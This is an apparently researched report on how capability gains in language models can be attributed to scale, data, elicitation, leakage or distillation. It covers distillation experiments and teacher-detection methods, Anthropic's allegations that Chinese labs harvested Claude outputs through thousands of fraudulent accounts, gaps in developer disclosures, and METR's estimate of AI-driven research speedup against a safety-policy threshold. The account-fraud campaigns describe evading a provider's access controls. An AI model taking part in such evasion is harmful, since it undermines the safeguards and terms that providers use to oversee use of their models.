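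Since then, base models have improved, and some teacher models now write out long reasoning traces, the working that leads to an answer. To test the detection method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on answers to about 1,000 difficult questions. These students' scores on MATH-500, shown in the table, give an idea of how much the traces matter.

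| Student | Before (%) | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B, no traces (%) | Taught by Qwen3-8B, with traces (%) | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B, with traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.0 | 36.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.8 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 53.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.6 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 29.4 |

Qwen3-8B is far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B but was the better teacher for the two Qwen students, so a teacher's size isn't all that matters. Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces are a likely explanation, although the teachers differ in other ways. Its responses averaged more than 8,000 words on these questions, and the researchers cut every response off at 2,048 tokens. Most of the training examples it produced therefore probably ended before the final answer, which suggests the students benefited from the early part of the reasoning.

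These gains don't prove that the students learned new mathematics. As in the Qwen dispute, a thousand examples may mainly have elicited knowledge the base model already had. The table also leaves out failures. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students and kept the 19 that improved on both MATH-500 and GSM8K. Four of the five they dropped were copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct distilled from one of the two reasoning models. The effect of distillation thus depends heavily on the student. The 2023 result still holds as a warning that convincingly imitating a teacher's style is poor evidence that a student has the teacher's abilities.

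A teacher that memorised a benchmark can also pass the answers on to its student. Its worked solutions may carry them, reworded, into the student's fine-tuning data, and a search of the student's pre-training text would miss them.

### Anthropic's access logs

The most detailed public allegations of distillation from closed models come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers further campaigns, including the largest Anthropic had measured.

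| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, gives the earlier figure as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

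Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, and that industry partners had seen the same behaviour in some cases. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the account is accurate, the switch is good evidence that MiniMax was deliberately collecting the best answers available. But only Anthropic holds the logs, and SCSP describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

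Even accurate counts wouldn't show how much the models gained:

- An exchange isn't the same as a training example. An AI agent may send dozens of requests to complete one programming task.
- Some exchanges had other uses. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.
- According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its replies as their own. Moonshot saved at least a portion of these exchanges, which leaves open how many it trained on.

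The controlled experiments show that the benefit of distillation is only loosely related to the number of examples. About 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B raised one student model's MATH-500 score by 13.6 points, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could have helped a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what they contained and what DeepSeek already had.

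Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* adds that the company can't quantify them precisely. In September, Anthropic said its own research had found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Such research can show what distillation is capable of, but measuring its effect on Qwen 3.7, one of the models Anthropic names, would require training that model again without Claude's answers.

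Anyone who tested Moonshot's online service while it was forwarding requests to Claude might have recorded Claude's score as that of one of Moonshot's own Kimi models. Running the published weights avoids this problem. The September report also accuses Alibaba of using Claude to help build its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments. Any resulting gain would depend on an American model but would not be distillation.

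Anthropic has an interest in emphasising distillation because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports American restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February post, Anthropic argues that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the restrictions don't work, when that progress depends in significant part on American models. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, the company also wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. None of this makes the logs false, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's countermeasures might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, which it would have little reason to risk if the traffic weren't real. Anthropic's policy interest is a better reason to doubt the claimed size of the effect than to doubt that the copying took place.

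### Accusations by the US government, and the replies

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. A day earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 ‘pretty good’*. On 8 September, three US security agencies published an advisory accusing six companies of distillation. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

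China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. This reply mainly defends the practice. The Foreign Ministry had answered the July accusation by offering another explanation for the gains. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) reports that its spokesperson attributed China's progress to "self-reliance".

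The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its February report, and Moonshot had not responded to the White House accusation when Brockman's interview appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation produced their large advances.

### What Chinese developers have published

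Reuters looked for evidence that doesn't depend on American access logs by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It reported the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026). The documents describe researchers and companies using American models to produce training data, as well as software that automates the process.

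Three of the papers show what this involves:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
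- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate programming agents.

Developers have little reason to invent such statements about their own work, so these papers are stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation. But they describe particular research models, and a paper about 10,750 examples can't show what a company used for its flagship model or how much that model gained. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters.

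Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too, as Reuters notes, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Whether a company broke those terms doesn't affect the size of the gain, because the same answers would train a student model equally well with or without permission.

### Finding the teacher from the student's probabilities

When neither logs nor documents are available, researchers can look for traces of a teacher in the student itself. A model that trained on a teacher's answers should find that teacher's writing more probable than before. Rawat and colleagues therefore compare the model with an earlier version of itself, which they call the reference. For a teacher's answer y to a prompt x, the score is:

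score = loss of the reference on y − loss of the student on y

The loss is the average per token, as in the training formula. Suppose the reference has a loss of 1.10 on teacher A's answers and the student has 0.80, which gives a score of 0.30. On teacher B's answers, the reference has 0.75 and the student has 0.70, a score of 0.05. The student's loss is lower on B's answers than on A's, but so is the reference's, because B writes plainly. The higher score for A therefore suggests that A was the teacher.

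The researchers first asked which of several candidates was the teacher, assuming that one of them was. The method identified the right one of four for all 19 students they had trained themselves. It also identified R1 among ten candidates for all seven publicly released models they tested that were known to be distilled from R1.

Deciding whether any of the candidates taught the model is harder. The method reports distillation if the same candidate scores highest on two separate sets of questions and its lead over the second-highest is clearly above a threshold on both. The researchers set the threshold using students with known teachers, then tested it on students they had left out. To measure false alarms, they removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the method reported distillation from another model.

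| Test | Distilled students detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New student, taught by GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| New student, taught by Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Released models taught by R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Teacher absent when the threshold was set | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The last row is the most relevant to a real dispute, where nobody has students known to have learned from the suspected teacher. Its false-alarm rate of 26% is far too high to support an accusation. When the researchers applied a single threshold from their own students to the released models, the margin gave the right result in only 15 of 28 cases, which is close to chance.

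The false-alarm tests also don't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a model that had never been distilled. Every student in them had learned from some teacher, which the researchers had removed from the list of candidates.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, address this by training models of both kinds. Starting from Llama 3.2 3B, they fine-tuned 50 models on the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 50 on reference answers that didn't come from that teacher. For each of 500 questions, they measured how well a suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning and how typical that result is of each group. They then added up the evidence:

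Λ = Σ log (likelihood among distilled models / likelihood among independent models)

Distilled and independent models overlap heavily on each question, so a single question provides little evidence. When the evidence was added over 500 questions, the two groups separated completely, and the test identified every distilled suspect without flagging an independent one. The estimated false-positive rate was about 2%. With only 50 independent models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, which is also about 2%.

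Chen and Du call the study preliminary and state three limitations. Training so many comparison models would be expensive at frontier scale, the auditor needs questions that the suspect trained on, and the comparison models must share the suspect's training procedure. None of the independent models learned from a different teacher's reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether the test could distinguish a student of Qwen from a student of a similar model.

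### Where detection goes wrong

Candidate teacher models can resemble one another, partly because they may have learned from one another, which makes it harder to identify the actual teacher. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, the highest-ranked candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ. This ranking does not establish that OpenAI distilled these Chinese models. The researchers point out that R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from OpenAI's o1, which could also have influenced GPT-OSS. They also had no suitable earlier version for comparison and had to use GPT-2 XL, so they consider the result highly uncertain.

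Their result for QwQ-32B is more convincing. They compared it with the preview version from November 2024, and R1 ranked clearly first. The dates fit, since R1 came out in January 2025, after the preview and before the final QwQ-32B in March. Alibaba had presented QwQ-32B as a demonstration of reinforcement learning, but if the training data included R1's answers, part of the gain came from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning rather than Alibaba's.

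Ordinary web text can produce the same kind of shift. People post answers from ChatGPT and Claude on websites, in public code and in shared datasets, and a newer model's training text contains more of them than its predecessor's did. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, 32 examples were enough to identify the teacher. A method this sensitive may detect accidental exposure. It also can't measure how much distillation contributed to a capability gain, because a student may be recognisable long before it is noticeably more capable.

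The method also needs the teacher's reasoning. With only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven released models. OpenAI and Anthropic hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning, so the method works worst for the teachers at the centre of the dispute.

To get around this for o1 and its successor o3, Rawat and colleagues used the unusually large number of special characters in those models' text. They measured how much harder o1's text became to predict, relative to the reference, when they replaced these characters with plain codes. The increase was 0.057 to 0.073 in four students of o1, at most 0.037 in nine models that had probably not learned from it, and 0.94 in DeepSeek-R1. R1's result is some evidence of o1's influence, but it is 13 times the largest value in a known student, which suggests that something else contributed. The reference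 for R1 was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, and the two differ in much besides the teacher. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation and helped to fund the study.

Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times notes. Many users rely on this sign, but it is weak evidence of deliberate distillation because a model can learn to say it from conversations that people have posted online. The answer "Claude" may even be true if the service is forwarding requests to Claude.

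### Estimates of how much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP, which is critical of Chinese distillation, acknowledges that benchmark scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

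The most specific estimate comes from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who thinks the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper puts the lag at three to six months, so on Khan's estimate distillation could be worth nearly that much progress.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. Besides distillation, the difference of about seven months includes the benefit of methods that American companies have already shown to work, training on the same specialised datasets, published research, leaked ideas and espionage. Khan estimates that losing distillation alone would nearly double the lag, while ChinaTalk estimates that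 losing all of these channels together would double it. Both can be right only if the other channels contribute very little or if Khan and ChinaTalk define distillation differently. Neither estimate comes from an experiment in which a Chinese company trained the same model without American outputs.

Evidence also supports the case for domestic research. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in making models more efficient, and gives the example of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin, though many of them work outside China.

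A percentage split between distillation and domestic work would be partly arbitrary because the two interact, as scale and technical text did in Minerva. A company whose own research produces a better base model may gain more from the same teacher model.

Anthropic's countermeasures come close to a natural experiment. The company says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Hindustan Times. If distillation matters as much as Khan believes, models trained since then should fall further behind. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag might grow to nine months. But chip rules are a confounder, because the United States tightened its restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in the same period. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases for lack of those chips.

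Comparing ByteDance with its rivals might help separate the two. ByteDance has banned the distillation of closed models since 2023, and in July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, extended the ban to all outside models. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. The new chip rules could affect ByteDance as well as its rivals, while the loss of Claude's answers should affect only the rivals that were using them. If those rivals now lose more ground than ByteDance, the difference would be a rough estimate of what distillation had contributed, provided that ByteDance has kept to its ban and the chip rules affect them all equally.

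## What developers disclose, and why attributions are often missing

The dispute over distillation is hard to settle partly because outsiders can't see what companies trained on. To divide a gain among scale, training data, elicitation and leakage, outsiders also need to know how much compute the developer used, what the training data contained, how the developer ran the test, and whether it searched its data for the test questions. Several research groups have counted how often developers publish this information.

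### Training data and compute

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*) examined 30 models and found that, for nine of them, developers had reported how much the training data overlapped with the tests. For four of these, the developers had released the training data, so anyone could measure the overlap. For the other five, they had published a method and statistics. Developers supplied new information about three more models when the researchers contacted them.

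*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their flagship models. No company met the standard for disclosing overlap between training and test data. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for the final training run, and five companies disclosed the amount of training data. The companies whose models probably used the most compute were also the least open about it, so trends of benchmark score against compute have the least reliable data at the highest levels of compute.

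*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators to the pre-training of 41 models or groups of models, all with downloadable weights. Developers disclosed the amount of data for 37 of them, the mix of subjects in the data for three, the final compute for two and the overlap between the data and tests for none.

The standard changed, so the drop from nine models in 30 to none doesn't show that developers became more secretive. Zhang, Klyman and their co-authors accepted open training data as an answer. Islam and Zaman gave no credit for overlap figures that covered only some of the benchmarks. Outsiders can search the data for 14 of their 41 entries, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3. The index's average score is also hard to compare between years. It fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine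 stayed the same. The Brazilian news report *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026) advises caution about the fall for this reason.

Islam and Zaman's comparison of releases under fixed criteria provides better evidence of a decline in disclosure. Of 24 pairs of successive releases within a model family, the later release scored lower in 11, higher in six and the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 across its series. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and their proportions, while the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 gave no equivalent breakdown.

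Lost disclosures matter for attribution even when the total score stays the same. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the documents for OLMo 3 no longer met the standard for disclosing final training compute. Estimating how much of the improvement came from scale requires that figure for both models. Later reports also often omit which parts of the earlier recipe still apply.

### Evaluation settings

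Test settings are much easier to publish than training data, but developers often leave them out too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature, token limit or prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat, because some reported settings may be missing from the databases that the researchers used.

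Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 51.9% of the groups of results that came from several organisations, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. A reader who takes the old model's score from one source and the new model's from another can easily mistake a difference in method for a gain.

A benchmark's name can also leave unclear what a score refers to. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH to a subset of MATH-500 published by one testing organisation.

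### Five flagship models

The table uses the index's results to show what five developers disclosed about the models that Wan and colleagues assessed. "No" means that the disclosure fell short of the index's standard, though in some cases the developer may have disclosed partial information.

| Disclosed | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
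| Compute for the final training run | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Amount of training data | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mix of subjects in the data | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Skills targeted in post-training | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other models it derives from | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability test results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | No | No | No | No | Yes |
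| Overlap between training data and tests | No | No | No | No | No |

For o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, an outsider could measure the effect of elicitation by changing the prompt, tools or number of attempts through each company's interface. They could not separate the effect of scale from that of training data, because the companies disclosed neither. Anthropic's disclosure about other models helps determine whether Claude 4 learned from a teacher model, but does not help with the other attribution questions.

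Outsiders can do more with DeepSeek-R1. They can make a rough estimate of its pre-training compute from its parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), using the 6 × N × D rule, and compare the model with a compute trend. Because the weights are public, they can also fine-tune the model or calculate the probability it assigns to test questions. But they can't train a version without some part of the data, because they don't have it. This is usual for open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for.

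For Granite 3.3, an outsider could use IBM's own compute figure and repeat the tests under the same conditions, but would still not know whether the test questions had leaked into the training data. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history. However, none of the 100 indicators requires an ablation or the previous model's score under the new model's test conditions, so a company could score 100 without disclosing enough for readers to tell what caused a gain.

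All five models date from 2025, and newer documents fill a few of the gaps. The harness comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 let a reader estimate the effect of elicitation, and the altered questions in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview make leakage an unlikely explanation for one benchmark score. None of these results separates the effect of compute from that of training data.

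### Why developers leave the causes out

Between releases, a developer may change the training text, the network's design, the post-training problems and the harness. It usually tests these changes on small models, then combines all the successful ones in one large run. Even the developer may not know how much each change contributed at full size.

Measuring what one data source contributed would be expensive. Wan and colleagues report that IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training. Repeating both stages without one data source would therefore add as much as 40% to the model's cost for a single comparison, and a factorial design would need several comparisons. A frontier model costs far more, and a repeated run would occupy chips that the company could use to train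 its next model.

Some of the secrecy also protects commercial value, because a table of ablations would show competitors which changes are worth copying. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their heavy investment in computing as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold the details.

Training data also brings legal risk. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over copyright, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could help future claimants. Contracts can also prevent a company from naming a supplier. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some other information.

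Wan and colleagues argue that these pressures can't be the whole explanation, because companies under similar conditions disclose such different amounts, and they conclude that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. IBM met all 34 indicators on data, compute and other resources, while Mistral met none. The comparison is a little unfair to the frontier companies, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may well demand such records, and IBM has less to lose by revealing how it built a small model.

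The case for secrecy is much weaker for evaluation settings and contamination checks. Competitors could learn almost nothing about how to build the model from a temperature, a token limit or the number of test questions found in a training corpus. More likely, companies omit these details because they publish scores partly to help sell the model, and an overlap count can only make a score less impressive.

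Academic researchers have fewer secrets, but they also have an incentive to credit their own methods. A paper is easier to publish if its new method caused the gain than if the gain came from more computation, a better prompt or a stronger teacher model. The weak starting scores that Chandak and colleagues found in seven reinforcement learning papers may be one result. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if researchers spend months tuning their own method and an afternoon on the baseline.

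### A gain with most of its record

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, an October 2026 paper, documents a capability gain well enough for readers to check much of it. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 recordings of a DeepSeek model carrying out long tasks in a computer terminal. Qwen's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.8% to 60.7%, a gain of about 12 tasks.

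The paper names the base model, teacher, harness and training settings, and gives the time limits and number of runs for several tests. The researchers repeated the training on two larger Qwen models, which improved by 13.1 and 15.0 points, so the gain doesn't depend on one base model.

They also compared their 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, which makes about five million possible pairs. No pair shared a run of 13 words. For looser matches, they split each description into all its runs of five words and calculated:

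J = (number of runs in both descriptions) / (number of runs in either)

The highest value was 0.006, as when two descriptions have 500 different runs between them and share three. The researchers then took the closest pairs by this and two other measures of shared wording, 190 in all. A language model read both descriptions in each pair and found no duplicates.

The audit makes copied tasks very unlikely. It is less able to rule out reworded ones, because the language model was given only pairs that already shared words. It also covered only the task descriptions, not the recordings or the text on which Alibaba had trained the base model. Leaked questions in that text would affect the scores both before and after fine-tuning, so they could explain the gain only if fine-tuning made the model better at recalling the answers.

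A reader can therefore attribute the 13.9 points to the fine-tuning data with some confidence. The researchers go further and credit the long, connected sequences of work in the recordings. Testing that claim requires a comparison with shorter recordings from the same teacher, matched for total tokens, which the paper's main results don't include. The paper's closest comparison is with another model built on Qwen3.5-27B, which used more than ten times as many recordings and scored 3.0 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That difference amounts to fewer than three tasks, and the number of recordings is a poor measure of how much data each model used when their lengths differ.

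Careful records can also reveal explanations for a gain that the scores alone don't show. The researchers gave the base model and the fine-tuned model up to 12 hours on each of four research problems. On one, combining three-dimensional scans, the fine-tuned model scored 49.0 and the base model 21.9. But the base model had stopped after 12 minutes, while the fine-tuned model used all 12 hours. Knowing when to continue is a useful skill, but the result doesn't show that the base model lacked the technical ability to score higher. Running it again with an instruction to keep working would test whether it did.

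On another problem, planning a robot's route, the base model worked for 11.4 hours. Its best solution had an average result of 286 on the practice cases, close to its rival's 281 (lower is better). It then removed a key part of the solution and submitted a version with a result of 466. The final scores of 14.6 and 39.7 therefore mainly reflect which model kept its best work. The researchers ran each model only once per problem, so chance may also have played a large part.

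Other papers fill some of the gaps in this audit. *WorkBorne* (2026), which also trains agents, searched all 15,485 of its training recordings for test instructions, including the agent's reasoning and the output of its tools. Such a search can find a test question that an agent came across while working, even if the original task never mentioned it. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), the report on a small model trained on one GPU, gives the exact rule for rejecting a training example, which must both share 13 consecutive words with a test item and have at least 60% of its wording in the same order. The final check removed 23 examples, and the report states how many came from each test. It adds that this does not prove zero contamination.

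### The minimum record

A reader doesn't need a developer's full recipe to check an attribution. The following record would be enough for most claims.

| What to publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the old and new models, and which parts of the recipe changed | Which causes are possible |
| Test version, subset, scoring rule, number of questions and number of runs | Whether the gain is larger than luck would explain |
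| Prompt, harness, tools, temperature, token limit and attempts for each score | Whether both models had comparable conditions |
| The old model's score under the new conditions | How much of the gain came from elicitation |
| Compute and number of tokens for each training stage | Whether the score fits the compute trend |
| New data chosen for this kind of task, and any other models whose outputs it includes | Whether task training or distillation is a likely cause |
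| Training data searched for test items, the matching rule and the number found | How much leakage the search could have missed |
| Scores with and without the matching items | Whether the known leaks affected the result |
| Every ablation behind the claim, with model size, number of seeds and any null results | Whether the evidence supports the size of the claimed effect |

Compute and data sources are the hardest items for a company to publish. It could give a range for compute, and let an outside auditor search the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the number of matches. For the other items, the company mostly has to write down what it already knows.

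The old model's score under the new conditions is probably the best value of all, because it requires no training.

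## How a wrong attribution distorts forecasts and safety judgments

The cause of a capability gain determines what the gain implies about later models. When developers publish too little to establish the cause, forecasters and safety teams have to assume one, and different assumptions lead to very different expectations.

| If the gain came from | Further gains depend on | Existing models |
|---|---|---|
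| Scale | Whether developers keep enlarging training runs | Have no hidden reserve |
| Training data suited to the task | Whether someone makes such data for other tasks | May gain as much from cheap fine-tuning |
| Elicitation | Whether better prompts and tools remain to be found | Can probably do more than their scores suggest |
| Leaked questions | Nothing, because the gain doesn't extend to new problems | Are weaker than their scores suggest |
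| Distillation | How fast the teacher model improves | May soon catch up by the same route |

Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of the old one, and the score on a test rises from 30% to 60%. Of the 30 points gained, 10 came from the larger training run, 8 from a code interpreter, 7 from practice on similar problems and 5 from leaked questions. A forecaster who attributes all 30 points to scale will expect another tenfold increase in compute to bring the score to 90%. If nothing else changes, it will bring the score to only about 70%. Reaching 90% through scale alone would take 1,000 times the compute. Because leaked answers don't help with new problems, the new model would solve only about 55% of a fresh set.

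This calculation assumes that the effects are additive and that each tenfold increase raises the score by the same number of points. The Minerva results show that both assumptions can be badly wrong.

A forecaster who ignores the causes of past gains may still be accurate for years. If each new model comes with a new tool or kind of training data worth 20 points, the score will keep rising by 30 points. The forecast goes wrong when one of the causes runs out.

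### Gains that may not repeat

In 2025, leading models' scores rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, says these improvements came largely without larger training runs. The article introduces an update to the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition also credits post-training with a growing share of progress, according to heise online. Bengio and colleagues infer that developers have more clever techniques to discover, so capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

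The same cause can support a slower forecast. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's measurements, calculates that the length of tasks models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of compute spending. Starting from 10-hour tasks today, models would reach 1,000-hour tasks in two years at the faster pace, or 90-hour tasks at the slower one.

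Part of the argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning's share of compute can no longer double. Related techniques already take up more than half of American companies' computing resources, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Once that share stops rising, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. Better methods could still keep progress fast, as Bengio and colleagues expect.

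Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. That explains why progress sped up, but whether the faster pace lasts depends on which part of reasoning training produced it.

The dispute over compute and algorithms matters most to forecasts in which compute stops growing, perhaps because of cost or a shortage of chips. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make it go six times as far, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Together they amount to a 24-fold increase in effective compute. If compute growth stopped and methods kept improving at the same rate, the remaining pace on a logarithmic scale would be:

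ln 6 / ln 24 ≈ 56%

But in Tillman's figures on scale-dependent algorithms, only about half of the efficiency gain, on a log scale, would have occurred with compute fixed at a low level. If that applied here, the pace would fall to about 28%. Both forecasters would have seen the same rise in scores until compute stopped growing.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has to solve an attribution problem to apply its own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to its models' abilities, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Applying it requires comparing the actual pace, which is difficult to measure, with the pace Anthropic would have had if its staff had worked without AI, which nobody can observe.

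*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. By then, METR was partway through an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its report of 5 November concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

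The main measurement is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure depends on which models are included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

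METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This removes an obvious confounder for the change in pace, but compute growing at a steady rate can still produce much of each year's progress without accelerating it.

METR's rough estimate is that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Let R be the new pace divided by the old one, and s the share of the increase that AI caused. Without AI, the pace would have been 1 + (1 − s)(R − 1), so the speedup due to AI is:

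AI-attributable speedup = R / (1 + (1 − s)(R − 1))

The table applies this formula to METR's figures, with s = 0.8.

| Total speedup (R) | Pace without AI | AI-attributable speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.14 |

A total speedup of exactly twofold meets a twofold test only if AI caused all of it. Anthropic falls short on METR's central figures but passes near the top of METR's range. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless reads the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her reading would fit if the test applied to the total pace, or if AI's help before October 2025 had already raised the pace METR used as its baseline.

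Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

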